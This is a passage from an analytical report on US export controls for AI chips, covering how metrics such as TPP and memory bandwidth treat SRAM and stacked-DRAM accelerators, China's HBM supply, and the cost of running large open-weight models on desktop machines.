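| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | 9,840 | 150 TB/s, SRAM | None in the package | Yes | Below both |
| d-Matrix Raptor (planned) | No official figure yet | 100 TB/s per card, stacked DRAM | 50,000 to 100,000 GB/s | Yes, if its TPP is 4,800 or more | Far above the bandwidth limit |

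The MI325X comes within half a per cent of the TPP limit, which suggests that officials chose the limit to fit that chip. The LPU's score is its 1,230 trillion operations per second multiplied by 8. Some of the DDR5 memory in an LPX rack might count towards DRAM bandwidth, depending on how it connects, but ordinary DDR5 is far too slow to bring a chip near 6,500 gigabytes per second.

Raptor has no official TPP because the rule takes the operation rate from the manufacturer's claims for a chip, and d-Matrix is still developing Raptor. But its memory bandwidth falls within the definition because the DRAM is a separate chip bonded to the processor. Even if each card has two packages and the exporter scores them separately, each package would have a bandwidth of about 50,000 gigabytes per second, nearly eight times the limit.

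The rule therefore treats the LPU and Raptor in opposite ways, although both chips are designed to read weights quickly. This is partly justified, because holding a trillion weights takes about 2,000 LPUs but only 32 Raptor cards, and a DRAM limit targets the kind of memory that lets a few chips run a large model. But this reasoning doesn't appear in the rule's explanation, which gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The rule was more likely written with only chips with external DRAM in mind.

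### Chips that could avoid a licence altogether

The LPU and Raptor can do more arithmetic than single-user decode requires. A designer could remove the excess to avoid the licence requirement, as Nvidia did with the H20.

Decode for one user at 8 bits can use only about 300 trillion of the LPU's operations per second, which corresponds to a TPP of 2,400. A version with slightly under a quarter of the LPU's arithmetic capacity would score just below 2,400 and decode almost as fast for a single user. If its die measured at least 750 square millimetres, its performance density would also be low enough for it to meet none of the tests in 3A090.

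Stacked DRAM would widen the gap. Suppose a company sold a package with 16 gigabytes of stacked DRAM, a bandwidth of 50 terabytes per second and a TPP of 1,592. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 are outside all four tests, whatever their density. Five of these packages could hold the 70-billion-weight model and, before communication delays, generate about 3,600 tokens per second for one user, compared with 69 on an H200. They would read a 2,000-token prompt in about 0.28 seconds, only twice as long as the H200 takes. The limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second would not affect them, because it applies to licence applications and the package would not need a licence on the basis of its TPP.

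Nobody has announced a chip like this, but each of its parts matches something that a company has already built or is developing. The chip could serve only a few users at once before its arithmetic units became the bottleneck, which would raise the cost per token. The Bureau of Industry and Security could also send the maker a notice like the one Nvidia received for the H20, but the agency would first have to learn about the chip, and the maker could sell it in the meantime.

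### Whether Nvidia can sell LPUs in China

In March 2026, Reuters reported that Nvidia was preparing a version of its Groq chips for Chinese customers, citing two unnamed sources (The Standard, *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market*). One source said the chips were neither weakened nor designed only for China, and could work in different kinds of systems (TrendForce, *NVIDIA's China-Ready LPUs Could Launch as Early as May; H200 Production Restarts*, 2026). Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the story "totally false" (update to Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version*, 2026).

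In August, The Information published a more detailed report, citing two Nvidia employees. It said that small shipments would begin by the end of 2026 and that several Chinese customers had placed orders. The LPU normally works beside Rubin GPUs, which Nvidia cannot sell in China, so the company had supposedly rewritten its software to pair the LPU with processors available there. The report also said that Nvidia had left the chip itself unchanged because it already complied with US export rules.

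Nvidia called this report incorrect too. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company has "no LPU sales in the China market today" and no China-specific LPU in its plans. Tom's Hardware notes that this is narrower than Huang's denial in March. The statement would not rule out later sales in China of the standard LPU, which is the chip both reports described. Still, the reports rely on anonymous sources, and there is no public evidence that an LPU has reached a Chinese customer.

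The claim about compliance is wrong if it means that Nvidia could ship the LPU without a licence, because the chip's TPP of 9,840 is about twice the level at which one is required. The claim is more plausible if it means that the chip is below both of the January 2026 limits and so might qualify for case-by-case review.

Whether Nvidia can apply under the easier policy for the Groq 3 LPU depends on a discrepancy within the rule. According to the rule's summary, the policy covers chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule appeared, on 15 January 2026. This condition would exclude the Groq 3 LPU, which Nvidia first showed in March and announced was in full production in August. But the amendments to the regulations omit the condition and include only the two performance limits and the certifications. The regulatory text would normally prevail over a summary, so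 Nvidia could apply under the easier policy. Officials have discretion over the decision, however, and could still cite the summary as a reason to refuse.

Another condition, in the regulatory text, would restrict early sales. For each product, the total TPP shipped to China may be at most half of what the maker has already shipped to customers for use in the United States, so a product with no US sales could not be shipped to China at all. If Nvidia had delivered 10,000 LPUs in the United States, it could send up to 5,000 to China. Those 5,000 LPUs would fill about 20 racks and hold 2.5 trillion weights at 8 bits, enough for a serious service.

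Beijing would also have to agree. As Tom's Hardware reports, Chinese officials had only recently told companies that they would permit some H200 imports.

### The November 2026 changes

The most recent major revision took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists four main changes. The revision restricts sales to overseas data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies, adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, tightens the rules for chip foundries and packaging firms, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. None of these alters a chip metric, and neither Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) nor Holland & Knight's *Controls In The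 Cloud* (2026) describes any revision to TPP or performance density.

The rule instead uses TPP to set a threshold for data centres. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the restriction begins when the chips available to Chinese companies exceed a combined TPP of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s, which is consistent with dividing 12 million by 15,832, the TPP of one such chip.

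The combined TPP limit allows about 1,219 LPUs, which would hold about 0.6 terabytes of weights and caches in SRAM. The H200s allowed under the same limit would hold nearly 107 terabytes in HBM. The combined limit is very strict on SRAM designs because each chip adds a lot of arithmetic and little storage. The January limits are too lenient on them because they don't account for the LPU's main advantage. The same score can therefore be too harsh or too lenient for one chip, depending on whether the rule applies it to single chips or to a whole installation.

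The change for foundries involves the number of transistors. A foundry or packaging company must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless it can show otherwise. In the February 2025 text, the ways to do so included having a trusted designer attest to the chip's TPP and density, or showing that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November rule leaves fewer of these options to designers in countries that face licence requirements. Holland & Knight warn that designers headquartered in Israel and some other countries cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless the agency has already approved them. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had only postponed a deadline in the same provision.

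Transistor counts do include SRAM. At six transistors per bit, the LPU's 500 megabytes take about 24 billion transistors, not counting its arithmetic circuits. But the 2025 text was more lenient with chips that have no HBM, allowing them up to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. It evidently treated the absence of HBM as a sign that a chip was less suitable for advanced AI, which was reasonable for GPUs but doesn't hold well for SRAM accelerators.

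### Better metrics

The simplest fix would be to count bandwidth from every kind of memory, with a minimum capacity. Without that minimum, the rule would cover far too many chips, because all modern processors have small SRAM caches that are much faster than external memory. Setting the minimum is awkward because conventional chips already have large caches. AMD's MI325X has 256 megabytes of SRAM, about half as much as an LPU. A minimum of 400 megabytes would separate the two today, but a designer could then avoid the rule by splitting the SRAM between smaller chips, so the rule would have to count all the chips in a package together.

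Chips also rank differently by memory bandwidth alone than by bandwidth and capacity together. The LPU has the most bandwidth of the five chips in the table, one and a half times as much as a whole Raptor card. But it comes last if we multiply each chip's memory capacity in gigabytes by its bandwidth in terabytes per second, which gives about 75 for the LPU, 384 for the H20, 677 for the H200, 1,536 for the MI325X and 3,200 for a Raptor card. Bandwidth shows how quickly a well-equipped operator could answer one user, while the product is a better guide to what a smuggler could do with a few chips. A regulator would have to decide which of these uses it wanted to prevent before choosing a formula.

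Officials could instead test chips on a real task, such as generating text with a standard open-weight model. The January rule already requires laboratory tests, so the idea is plausible, and a test would measure useful performance whatever the memory technology. But the result would depend on software, which can improve after the sale, and on how many chips the laboratory connected. A single LPU cannot hold even a small language model, and an HC1 can run only one model. Designers would also not learn whether a chip needed a licence until it was finished, when it would be too late to change the design.

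Some compute-governance researchers doubt that a single figure can work for every kind of chip. They propose modeling progress separately for each class of hardware, based on what limits it. For SRAM chips, the limits are memory density and the difficulty of connecting many chips. For Cerebras's wafer-sized processors, they include the foundry's capacity to make them. For GPUs, an important limit is how much of their peak performance operators can use. Each model would cover the chip's design, manufacture and deployment, and the researchers would revise it when engineers overcame one of the limits.

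That approach would describe the hardware much better than TPP does. A forecaster using it would have had reason to examine stacked DRAM before the first product shipped. But it is meant to measure and predict progress, and it would work badly as a legal test. Exporters would have to decide which class their chip belonged to, and many designs combine several. Corsair has both SRAM and ordinary DRAM, and Nvidia sells the LPU as an extension of a GPU rack. If one class had looser limits than another, companies would have an incentive to design for it, and lawyers would argue over which chips qualified.

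A small company can calculate TPP from a data sheet in a minute, and a customs officer or a court can check the result. TPP is also still a sensible measure for training and prefill, which depend mainly on arithmetic. It is a weaker measure for decode, which the government can no longer treat as a side issue because, in the November rule, it gave running advanced models, as well as training them, as a reason for the controls.

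It would be better to keep TPP and add a separate licence trigger for memory bandwidth that includes SRAM above a minimum capacity and memory built into the processor die. This would cover the low-arithmetic chips described above, which the present DRAM limit misses because it applies only when a licence is already required. It would also cover some harmless products, such as network processors with large memories, so it would need exemptions. Officials could begin by adding SRAM capacity and bandwidth to the specifications that licence applicants must report, which would cost exporters almost nothing and give the agency data for setting the threshold. Models of each architecture would also help the agency set the threshold and later review the limits.

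## Which supply bottlenecks the new chips still need

Governments can control AI chips because few companies can make them. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, account for 97 per cent of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), and only a handful of foundries can make the advanced logic chips used with it. Most of the new designs don't use HBM. But every one that has run a large model at high speed came from an advanced foundry, and some of the others depend on another scarce type of memory.

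### What each design depends on

The table shows what one example of each design needs. The Ascend 950PR, from the Chinese company Huawei, is a conventional AI chip that uses slower memory instead of HBM.

| Design | Logic process | HBM | Other DRAM | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | TSMC, 3 nm | 288 GB per GPU | In the host computers | Logic and HBM side by side on an interposer |
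| Groq 3 LPU (SRAM) | Samsung, 4 nm | None | 12 TB of DDR5 per rack | No memory to attach |
| d-Matrix Raptor (stacked DRAM, planned) | TSMC, 4 nm | None | 32 GB of custom DRAM per card | Logic bonded on top of DRAM |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | SMIC, 7 nm class | None | 128 GB, probably similar to LPDDR | Several dies in one package |
| Taalas HC1 (hard-wired) | TSMC, 6 nm | None | None on the chip | Single chip |
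| Analog arrays | 28 nm in the gain-cell simulation | None | Possibly, for the KV cache | Depends on the design |

An interposer is a flat piece of silicon with dense wiring that connects the logic to the HBM stacks beside it. Raptor doesn't need HBM stacks, but it needs a DRAM chip that no memory maker has in its catalogue. Tom's Hardware points out that only three companies make leading-edge DRAM in volume, and all three are giving capacity to HBM4. d-Matrix may therefore have to compete with the GPU makers for the same production lines. Alternatively, it could keep using its current, less advanced DRAM, which more factories may be able to make.

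Engineers lay out all these chips with electronic computer-aided design (ECAD) software, which gives the United States another point of control. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added controls on ECAD software for packages that combine several chips and on software for multipatterning, a way of printing fine circuits with older lithography machines by exposing a layer several times. The rule also gives a software key, the code that unlocks or renews a program, the same legal status as the program. If providing a program to a company on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, requires a licence, so does renewing that company's access, even if it has used the program for years.

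The packaging software controls matter most for stacked designs such as Raptor. They have little effect on the HC1, which is a single chip.

### The December 2024 controls on HBM

The same rule was the first to restrict HBM sales to China as a whole. Earlier rules had covered AI chips but mostly left Chinese companies free to buy the memory and attach it to processors of their own, as the Washington think tank CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains. The new paragraph, 3A090.c, uses this measure:

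memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

Exporters need a licence to send a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China if its bandwidth density, measured in gigabytes per second per square millimetre, is above 2. A stack that covers 110 square millimetres and supplies 440 gigabytes per second has a density of 4. A stack with half the area and half the bandwidth has the same density, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by selling smaller stacks in larger numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

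An exception to the licence requirement covers HBM stacks with a density below 3.3. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries. It must sell directly to the company designing the finished chip and ship directly to the packaging site, and the finished chip must normally fall below the limits on TPP and performance density. If the site is not run by a company from an approved country, it must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who counts the HBM stacks in them. If the discrepancy is more than 1 per cent, the exporter must resolve it before shipping more. CSIS gives 3.3 as the level at which country-wide controls begin, but the licence requirement begins at 2. In practice, the exception lets China buy HBM2, a generation from 2016, for uses other than advanced AI chips.

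The rule applies to Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea because they make their memory with American equipment. US export controls cover such goods even if they never enter the United States.

The density limit also covers DRAM that does not follow the industry's HBM standard, so it can apply to stacked designs such as d-Matrix's Raptor. At 11.4 megabytes per square millimetre, Raptor's 32 gigabytes take up about 2,800 square millimetres of DRAM. Its bandwidth of 100 terabytes per second then gives a density of about 36 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, 18 times the limit. d-Matrix's supplier would probably need a licence to sell the bare DRAM to a Chinese chip designer.

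3A090.c no longer applies to the memory once a manufacturer packages it with a processor, provided that processing is the package's main function. Officials then look only at the processor's TPP and performance density, plus the newer DRAM-bandwidth limit if the exporter applies to sell to China. An exporter can therefore ship memory to China inside a chip with little arithmetic capacity, even though it could not sell that memory there separately.

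According to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese firms took advantage of this in late 2024 and early 2025 by loosely attaching Samsung HBM to very simple processors, so that buyers in China could remove the memory and use it elsewhere. The research firm SemiAnalysis considers the problem contained because the firms' revenues have returned to normal. In a 2026 study of Huawei's chip production, Epoch AI still assumes that smuggled HBM will supply about 80,000 Huawei chips this year, though it calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

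Legal chip sales could bring more HBM into China. The January 2026 policy lets US officials approve H200 exports to China case by case, and each H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM. About 163,000 H200s would contain as much HBM as Epoch AI expects Chinese memory makers to supply for Huawei chips in 2026.

### How much HBM China can make

China's leading DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is building up HBM production. In February 2026, AI Frontiers published a best guess that Chinese manufacturers would produce about 7 million HBM dies that year, mostly of the HBM3 generation. That would be enough for about 600,000 AI chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. The estimate assumes that each chip uses eight HBM stacks and that 70 per cent of the packaged chips work.

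The arithmetic is right only if "dies" means complete stacks, each of which contains several DRAM dies. In that case, 7 million × 0.7 ÷ 8 gives about 610,000 chips. If the 7 million were individual dies in stacks of eight, they would be enough for fewer than 80,000 chips.

Other estimates are lower. SemiAnalysis projected in 2025 that CXMT would make 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips (The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*). Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, which use four stacks each. Huawei gets about three-quarters of their output in this model, so the national total would be about 310,000 chips if other Chinese designers used the rest equally well.

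Much of the disagreement may be about timing. Epoch AI starts from a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. It assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of the year and that turning a wafer into a finished AI chip takes five months. Without these two assumptions, its estimate for 2026 would be four times as high, at nearly a million chips.

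The lower estimates look more reliable. A factory that expands during the year produces much less than its December rate implies, and AI Frontiers describes its own figures as highly uncertain. CXMT has also had trouble with HBM3. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that the company had delivered samples to Huawei, with mass production planned for 2026. But a later Korean report, relayed in Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, said the memory was still in testing and unlikely to enter mass production within the year. The 950DT needs HBM3 or later, so if the Korean report is correct, even an estimate of 240,000 chips may be too high.

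A 950DT does about half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so 240,000 of them do about as much as 120,000 H100s. The 950DT's memory bandwidth is slightly higher than the H100's, at 4 terabytes per second.

Huawei can also use stockpiled foreign HBM. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks before the controls took effect, including 7 million that Samsung reportedly shipped in the month between their announcement and enforcement. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips that year, only 16 per cent of them with domestic HBM.

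Half of those chips are 950PRs, which have no HBM. Each has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, so it could hold the dense 70-billion-weight model described earlier but generate at most about 23 tokens per second for one user, compared with 57 for a 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, where slow memory matters less, and saves its HBM for decode. The controls have therefore made fast decode scarce, though Huawei still makes AI chips.

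### SRAM chips need more logic silicon

SRAM chips such as the LPU contain no HBM, so a shortage of HBM or an export ban on it doesn't affect their production. But they store weights on logic silicon, which also comes from a small number of foundries, and they need far more of that silicon per weight than chips that use HBM.

By the earlier count, storing a trillion weights at 8 bits takes four Rubin GPUs, 23 of Cerebras's wafer-sized processors or 2,000 LPUs. Each GPU has two large logic dies, and a wafer holds about 60 such dies, so the four GPUs need less than a seventh of a logic wafer, plus the DRAM wafers for their HBM. The LPUs need about 14 to 33 wafers, assuming 60 to 140 chips per wafer. An SRAM design therefore needs roughly 100 to 250 times as much advanced logic silicon per stored weight as the GPUs, before allowing for defects.

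Samsung has increased LPU production from about 9,000 wafers to about 15,000, according to Tom's Hardware. On the same assumptions, 15,000 wafers would hold between 450 and 1,050 copies of a trillion-weight model. The same number of GPU wafers would provide the logic for about 450,000 GPUs. Those GPUs could hold more than 100,000 copies, but they would need about 130 million gigabytes of HBM4.

Each copy of a model held in SRAM can generate tokens much faster, so the extra silicon is not all wasted. An operator with enough demand can spread the cost over many users. The disadvantage is greatest for a buyer who wants one private copy of a large model and has too few users to use the silicon fully.

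The trade could still be attractive for China. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that the foundry SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. In its baseline scenario, Huawei's AI chips need at most 20,000 of those wafers a month, and it expected HBM to replace logic as the main constraint. SRAM also gains little from newer processes, as d-Matrix's chief executive has said, so SMIC's lag behind TSMC would matter less for an SRAM chip than for a GPU.

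If SMIC set aside 10,000 wafers a month for SRAM chips, and each wafer stored as much as one of Samsung's, a year's production could hold about 3,600 to 8,400 copies of a trillion-weight model. The 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate, with 96 gigabytes each, could hold about 23,000 copies. Defects would lower the SRAM figure, perhaps by a lot, and SMIC's phone and computer customers want the same wafers. Even so, an SRAM programme could add noticeably to China's inference capacity without any HBM, and an export policy focused only on memory would not prevent it.

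### Analog and stacked chips on older processes

A more ambitious way around the controls would be to avoid leading-edge logic as well, by using an older process. Many foundries offer 28-nanometre processes, which use planar transistors and fall outside the main US controls on advanced manufacturing. A 7-nanometre process is old by TSMC's standards, but the controls still cover it, and SMIC runs its version with imported lithography machines.

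Analog arrays are the best candidates for 28-nanometre production because their memory devices do most of the computing and do not need the smallest transistors. The Peking University resistive-memory chip described earlier was built and measured, but it solved matrix equations and did not generate text. There appears to be no published measurement of a large language model running on a Chinese analog chip. The claim that analog designs could replace advanced logic therefore rests on simulations and on small chips built for other tasks.

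Stacking is closer to production. A smartphone chip due in 2026 uses Huawei's LogicFolding method, which splits a circuit between two layers of logic and bonds them face to face. According to Epoch AI, Huawei reports 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre of chip area, 41 per cent less power and a 13 per cent higher peak clock speed. The last two gains do not occur together. Huawei measured the power saving with the new chip running more slowly and at a lower voltage than its predecessor, and the higher clock speed at full voltage.

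These figures are also for a small chip that draws about 10 watts. A defect rate that leaves 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies working would leave only about 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. If the manufacturer bonded dies in pairs without testing them first, about half of the stacked phone chips would work, but only 1 or 2 per cent of the large stacks would. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in its AI chips until 2030.

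Bonding DRAM to logic, as d-Matrix does, might help China sooner because decode depends more on memory bandwidth than on transistors. The simulated 7-nanometre design mentioned earlier had four times the 950DT's bandwidth, but no measured performance is available for it. A working version would still need logic from SMIC, so China would still depend on advanced wafers, but it would get more inference from the ones it can already make.

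US equipment controls would only partly obstruct such a chip. They cover some tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that carry signals through a die. Raptor has these in its DRAM, so a Chinese chip with the same layout would need them too. But the machines that align and bond wafers are largely uncontrolled. Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, made 45 per cent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal, and Besi's customers may want the machines for other products. AI Frontiers recommends restricting bonding tools mainly because future HBM will need them, and the case is stronger if the same tools can also make a replacement for HBM.

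### The memory shortage

Even without regulation, a memory shortage is now slowing the spread of cheap inference. Memory makers have moved production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and DRAM prices rose by an estimated 50 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to AI Frontiers. Tom's Hardware reports that contract prices rose by another 90 to 95 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. If both figures apply to the same products, prices nearly tripled in six months. J.P. Morgan expects DRAM prices at the end of 2026 to be more than five times their level at the start of 2024.

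The shortage may last. SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told Reuters in July that demand would exceed his company's capacity "even beyond 2030". He benefits if customers believe this and sign long contracts, but buyers are acting as if they believe him. Nvidia, for example, is reportedly testing versions of its Rubin Ultra GPU with as little as 192 gigabytes of HBM, down from the terabyte described in early reports.

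HBM accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip. If its price doubled and nothing else changed, the chip would cost about 50 per cent more to make. At the rate of hardware improvement that Gundlach and colleagues used, this would cancel out 12 to 18 months of progress. Customers might see a smaller increase, because chip prices also include large profit margins, and better algorithms would continue to reduce costs. Zhu's index of token prices did not fall in the first half of 2026. A memory shortage would tend to have this effect, but his data cannot show that it was the cause.

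The shortage affects the new designs unevenly. Raptor needs custom DRAM from an industry with little spare capacity, and a Corsair server needs about 2 terabytes of LPDDR5 to run a large model. The HC1 needs no DRAM for its weights, and an LPU can keep its weights in SRAM. High memory prices therefore make SRAM and hard-wired chips more competitive, even though they use more logic silicon. Nvidia's product line may already reflect this. In 2025, the company announced the Rubin CPX, an inference chip with GDDR7 memory, but it left the chip out of its March 2026 presentation and showed the Groq LPX rack instead. Tom's Hardware concludes that Nvidia has probably dropped the CPX, though the company has not confirmed it.

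## Running capable models on local and scattered machines

Desktop computers can now run open-weight models with several hundred billion weights at a tolerable speed for one user, and the largest desktops can barely fit a model with a trillion. The memory shortage has more than doubled the price of the largest Mac desktop since 2025, but developers keep releasing better models in sizes that fit cheaper machines.

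### What lets a large model fit on a desk

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits saves memory but loses some accuracy. A developer can limit the loss by simulating the rounding during training, so that the model adapts to it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, did this with Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion weights it published on 27 July 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The company simulated 4-bit storage from the first stage of fine-tuning onwards, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. Anyone who downloads K3 therefore gets weights already adapted to 4 bits and doesn't need to round them.

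K3 is also a mixture-of-experts model. It uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so the machine reads only the 104 billion weights that are active for that token.

The graphics processor also needs fast access to the memory. In an ordinary PC, it has its own fast memory, which is usually small. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes. Part of a bigger model has to go in the computer's main memory, which is slower and which the graphics processor reaches over a slow connection. Apple's desktops use unified memory, a single pool that the main processor and the graphics processor share, so the graphics processor can read a model of several hundred gigabytes directly.

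### A trillion weights on one machine

Take a model with a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active for each token, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each:

storage = 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes

data read per token = 32 × 10^9 × 0.5 bytes = 16 gigabytes

maximum speed = 800 gigabytes per second ÷ 16 gigabytes = 50 tokens per second

The bandwidth in this example is close to that of the 2025 Mac Studio with Apple's M3 Ultra chip, which YugaTech's *Apple Mac Studio (2025)* lists at 819 gigabytes per second. A dense model of the same size would have to read all 500 gigabytes for every token, so it could produce at most 1.6 tokens per second on that machine.

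Apple says the current M5 Ultra version has a bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second, which raises the maximum to 75 tokens per second. Real speeds are lower because the machine must also read the KV cache. Long prompts are a bigger weakness because prefill speed depends on arithmetic speed. Processing a 100,000-token prompt with this model takes about 6.4 × 10^15 operations. At an illustrative sustained rate of 50 trillion operations per second, a desktop would need about two minutes to start answering, compared with just over three seconds for an H200 at its peak rate.

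A model with a trillion weights may not fit in 512 gigabytes of memory, even at about 4 bits per weight. Memory makers count in binary units, so a "512 GB" machine holds about 550 billion bytes. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, has 1.04 trillion weights, 32.6 billion of them active. At exactly 4 bits each, they would take up 520 billion bytes. But in MXFP4, the format that K3 uses, every 32 weights also share an 8-bit scaling factor, which brings the average to 4.25 bits and K2's total to 553 billion bytes. The operating system and the KV cache need space too. Lattice (2026), an unsigned project note, concluded that the similar Kimi K2.5 was too large for an M3 Ultra Mac Studio in practice, which is weak evidence but agrees with the arithmetic. An owner would have to round some of the weights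 to 3 bits or link two machines.

The cheapest 512-gigabyte Mac Studio costs $22,299 with an M5 Ultra chip, up from $9,499 with an M3 Ultra in March 2025, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). Apple withdrew the 512-gigabyte option in March 2026 as memory became scarce, and the 256-gigabyte option by May. The 512-gigabyte option returned on 28 October with a wait of seven to eight weeks, according to Appleosophy's *Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM now available; starts at $22,299* (2026). For about seven months, nobody could buy a new Mac that would hold even a trimmed trillion-weight model.

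Smaller models now offer much of the same ability. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open-source model with 375 billion weights, 23 billion of them active. Its developers report that it ranks first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and agentic work, where a model uses tools to complete multi-step tasks. It is weaker on expert-level science. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 188 gigabytes, so it would fit on an M5 Ultra with 256 gigabytes of memory. The University of Michigan Tech Shop lists one for $11,219 (*Mac Studio, 2026, Apple M5 Ultra, 4TB SSD, 256GB RAM, 80-Core GPU*).

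*K2-Horizon* ranks its model second to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, but the comparison appears to have left out K3. Moonshot AI reports that K3 scored 88.3 on that test and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7.

K3 is too big for any single desktop machine described here. At four bits per weight it would take up 1.4 terabytes, but Thunder Compute, a cloud company, puts its actual size at about 1.56 terabytes. Scaling factors account for roughly half of the difference, and parts of the model stored at higher precision probably account for the rest.

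Digital Trends' *Apple’s M5 Ultra Mac Studio gets a huge AI boost* (2026) reports that owners can pool the memory of several Mac Studios over a fast cable. Three 512-gigabyte machines would barely hold K3, while four would leave room for long conversations. Apple says four linked machines run inference up to three times as fast as one. If K3 sped up as much, one user could get up to about 69 tokens per second.

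| Model | Weights, total and active | Size at 4 bits | Read per token | Maximum speed at 1.2 TB/s | Mac Studio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion, 23 billion | 188 GB | 11.5 GB | 104 tokens/s | One with 256 GB, about $11,200 |
| Worked example | 1 trillion, 32 billion | 500 GB | 16 GB | 75 tokens/s | One with 512 GB, $22,299, with little room to spare |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | 1,400 GB (about 1,560 GB in practice) | 52 GB | 23 tokens/s if the machines work in turn | Four with 512 GB, about $89,200 |

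Four Mac Studios cost less than a tenth of the $1 million that Manuel Botija of Axelera gives as the minimum for a rack of GPUs, according to Stevens. If each draws at most 480 watts, like the 2025 model, the four together use at most about as much power as an electric heater. No one appears to have published a measurement of K3 on such a cluster, so this shows only that the memory and bandwidth are sufficient.

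### How far local models lag behind the frontier

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to a study Epoch AI published in May 2026. The study uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap has widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI found a lag of three months and 7 points.

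Individual scores are less certain than these averages suggest. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, but their margins of error overlap. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed K2.6's level by November 2025, five months earlier.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the distance to the best model available. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), an individual's analysis of a different index, gives an example. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. Open-weight users can therefore lack much of what closed-model customers have even when the lag is short, especially just after a large jump.

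K3 narrowed the gap further, but Moonshot AI concedes that the model still trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 scored 93.5 per cent on the GPQA Diamond science test, against 94.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was larger on CritPt, a much harder science test, where K3 scored 23.4 and Sol 32.3. Moonshot ran many of the comparisons itself.

These figures describe models of any size, including some that need a server. In its latest estimate for models that fit on one gaming card, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that an RTX 5090, then priced under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen3 model with about 31 billion weights, released in July 2025, scored 53 on one general index, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular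 benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

Epoch AI's 2026 scores provide a rough check on whether the range still holds. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, scored 144.9 in February 2026. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size takes up about 18 gigabytes and fits on the card. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the small model was at least ten months behind, which is consistent with the older estimate. However, one model is not enough to establish a trend, and the hosted version may perform better than a compressed copy run at home.

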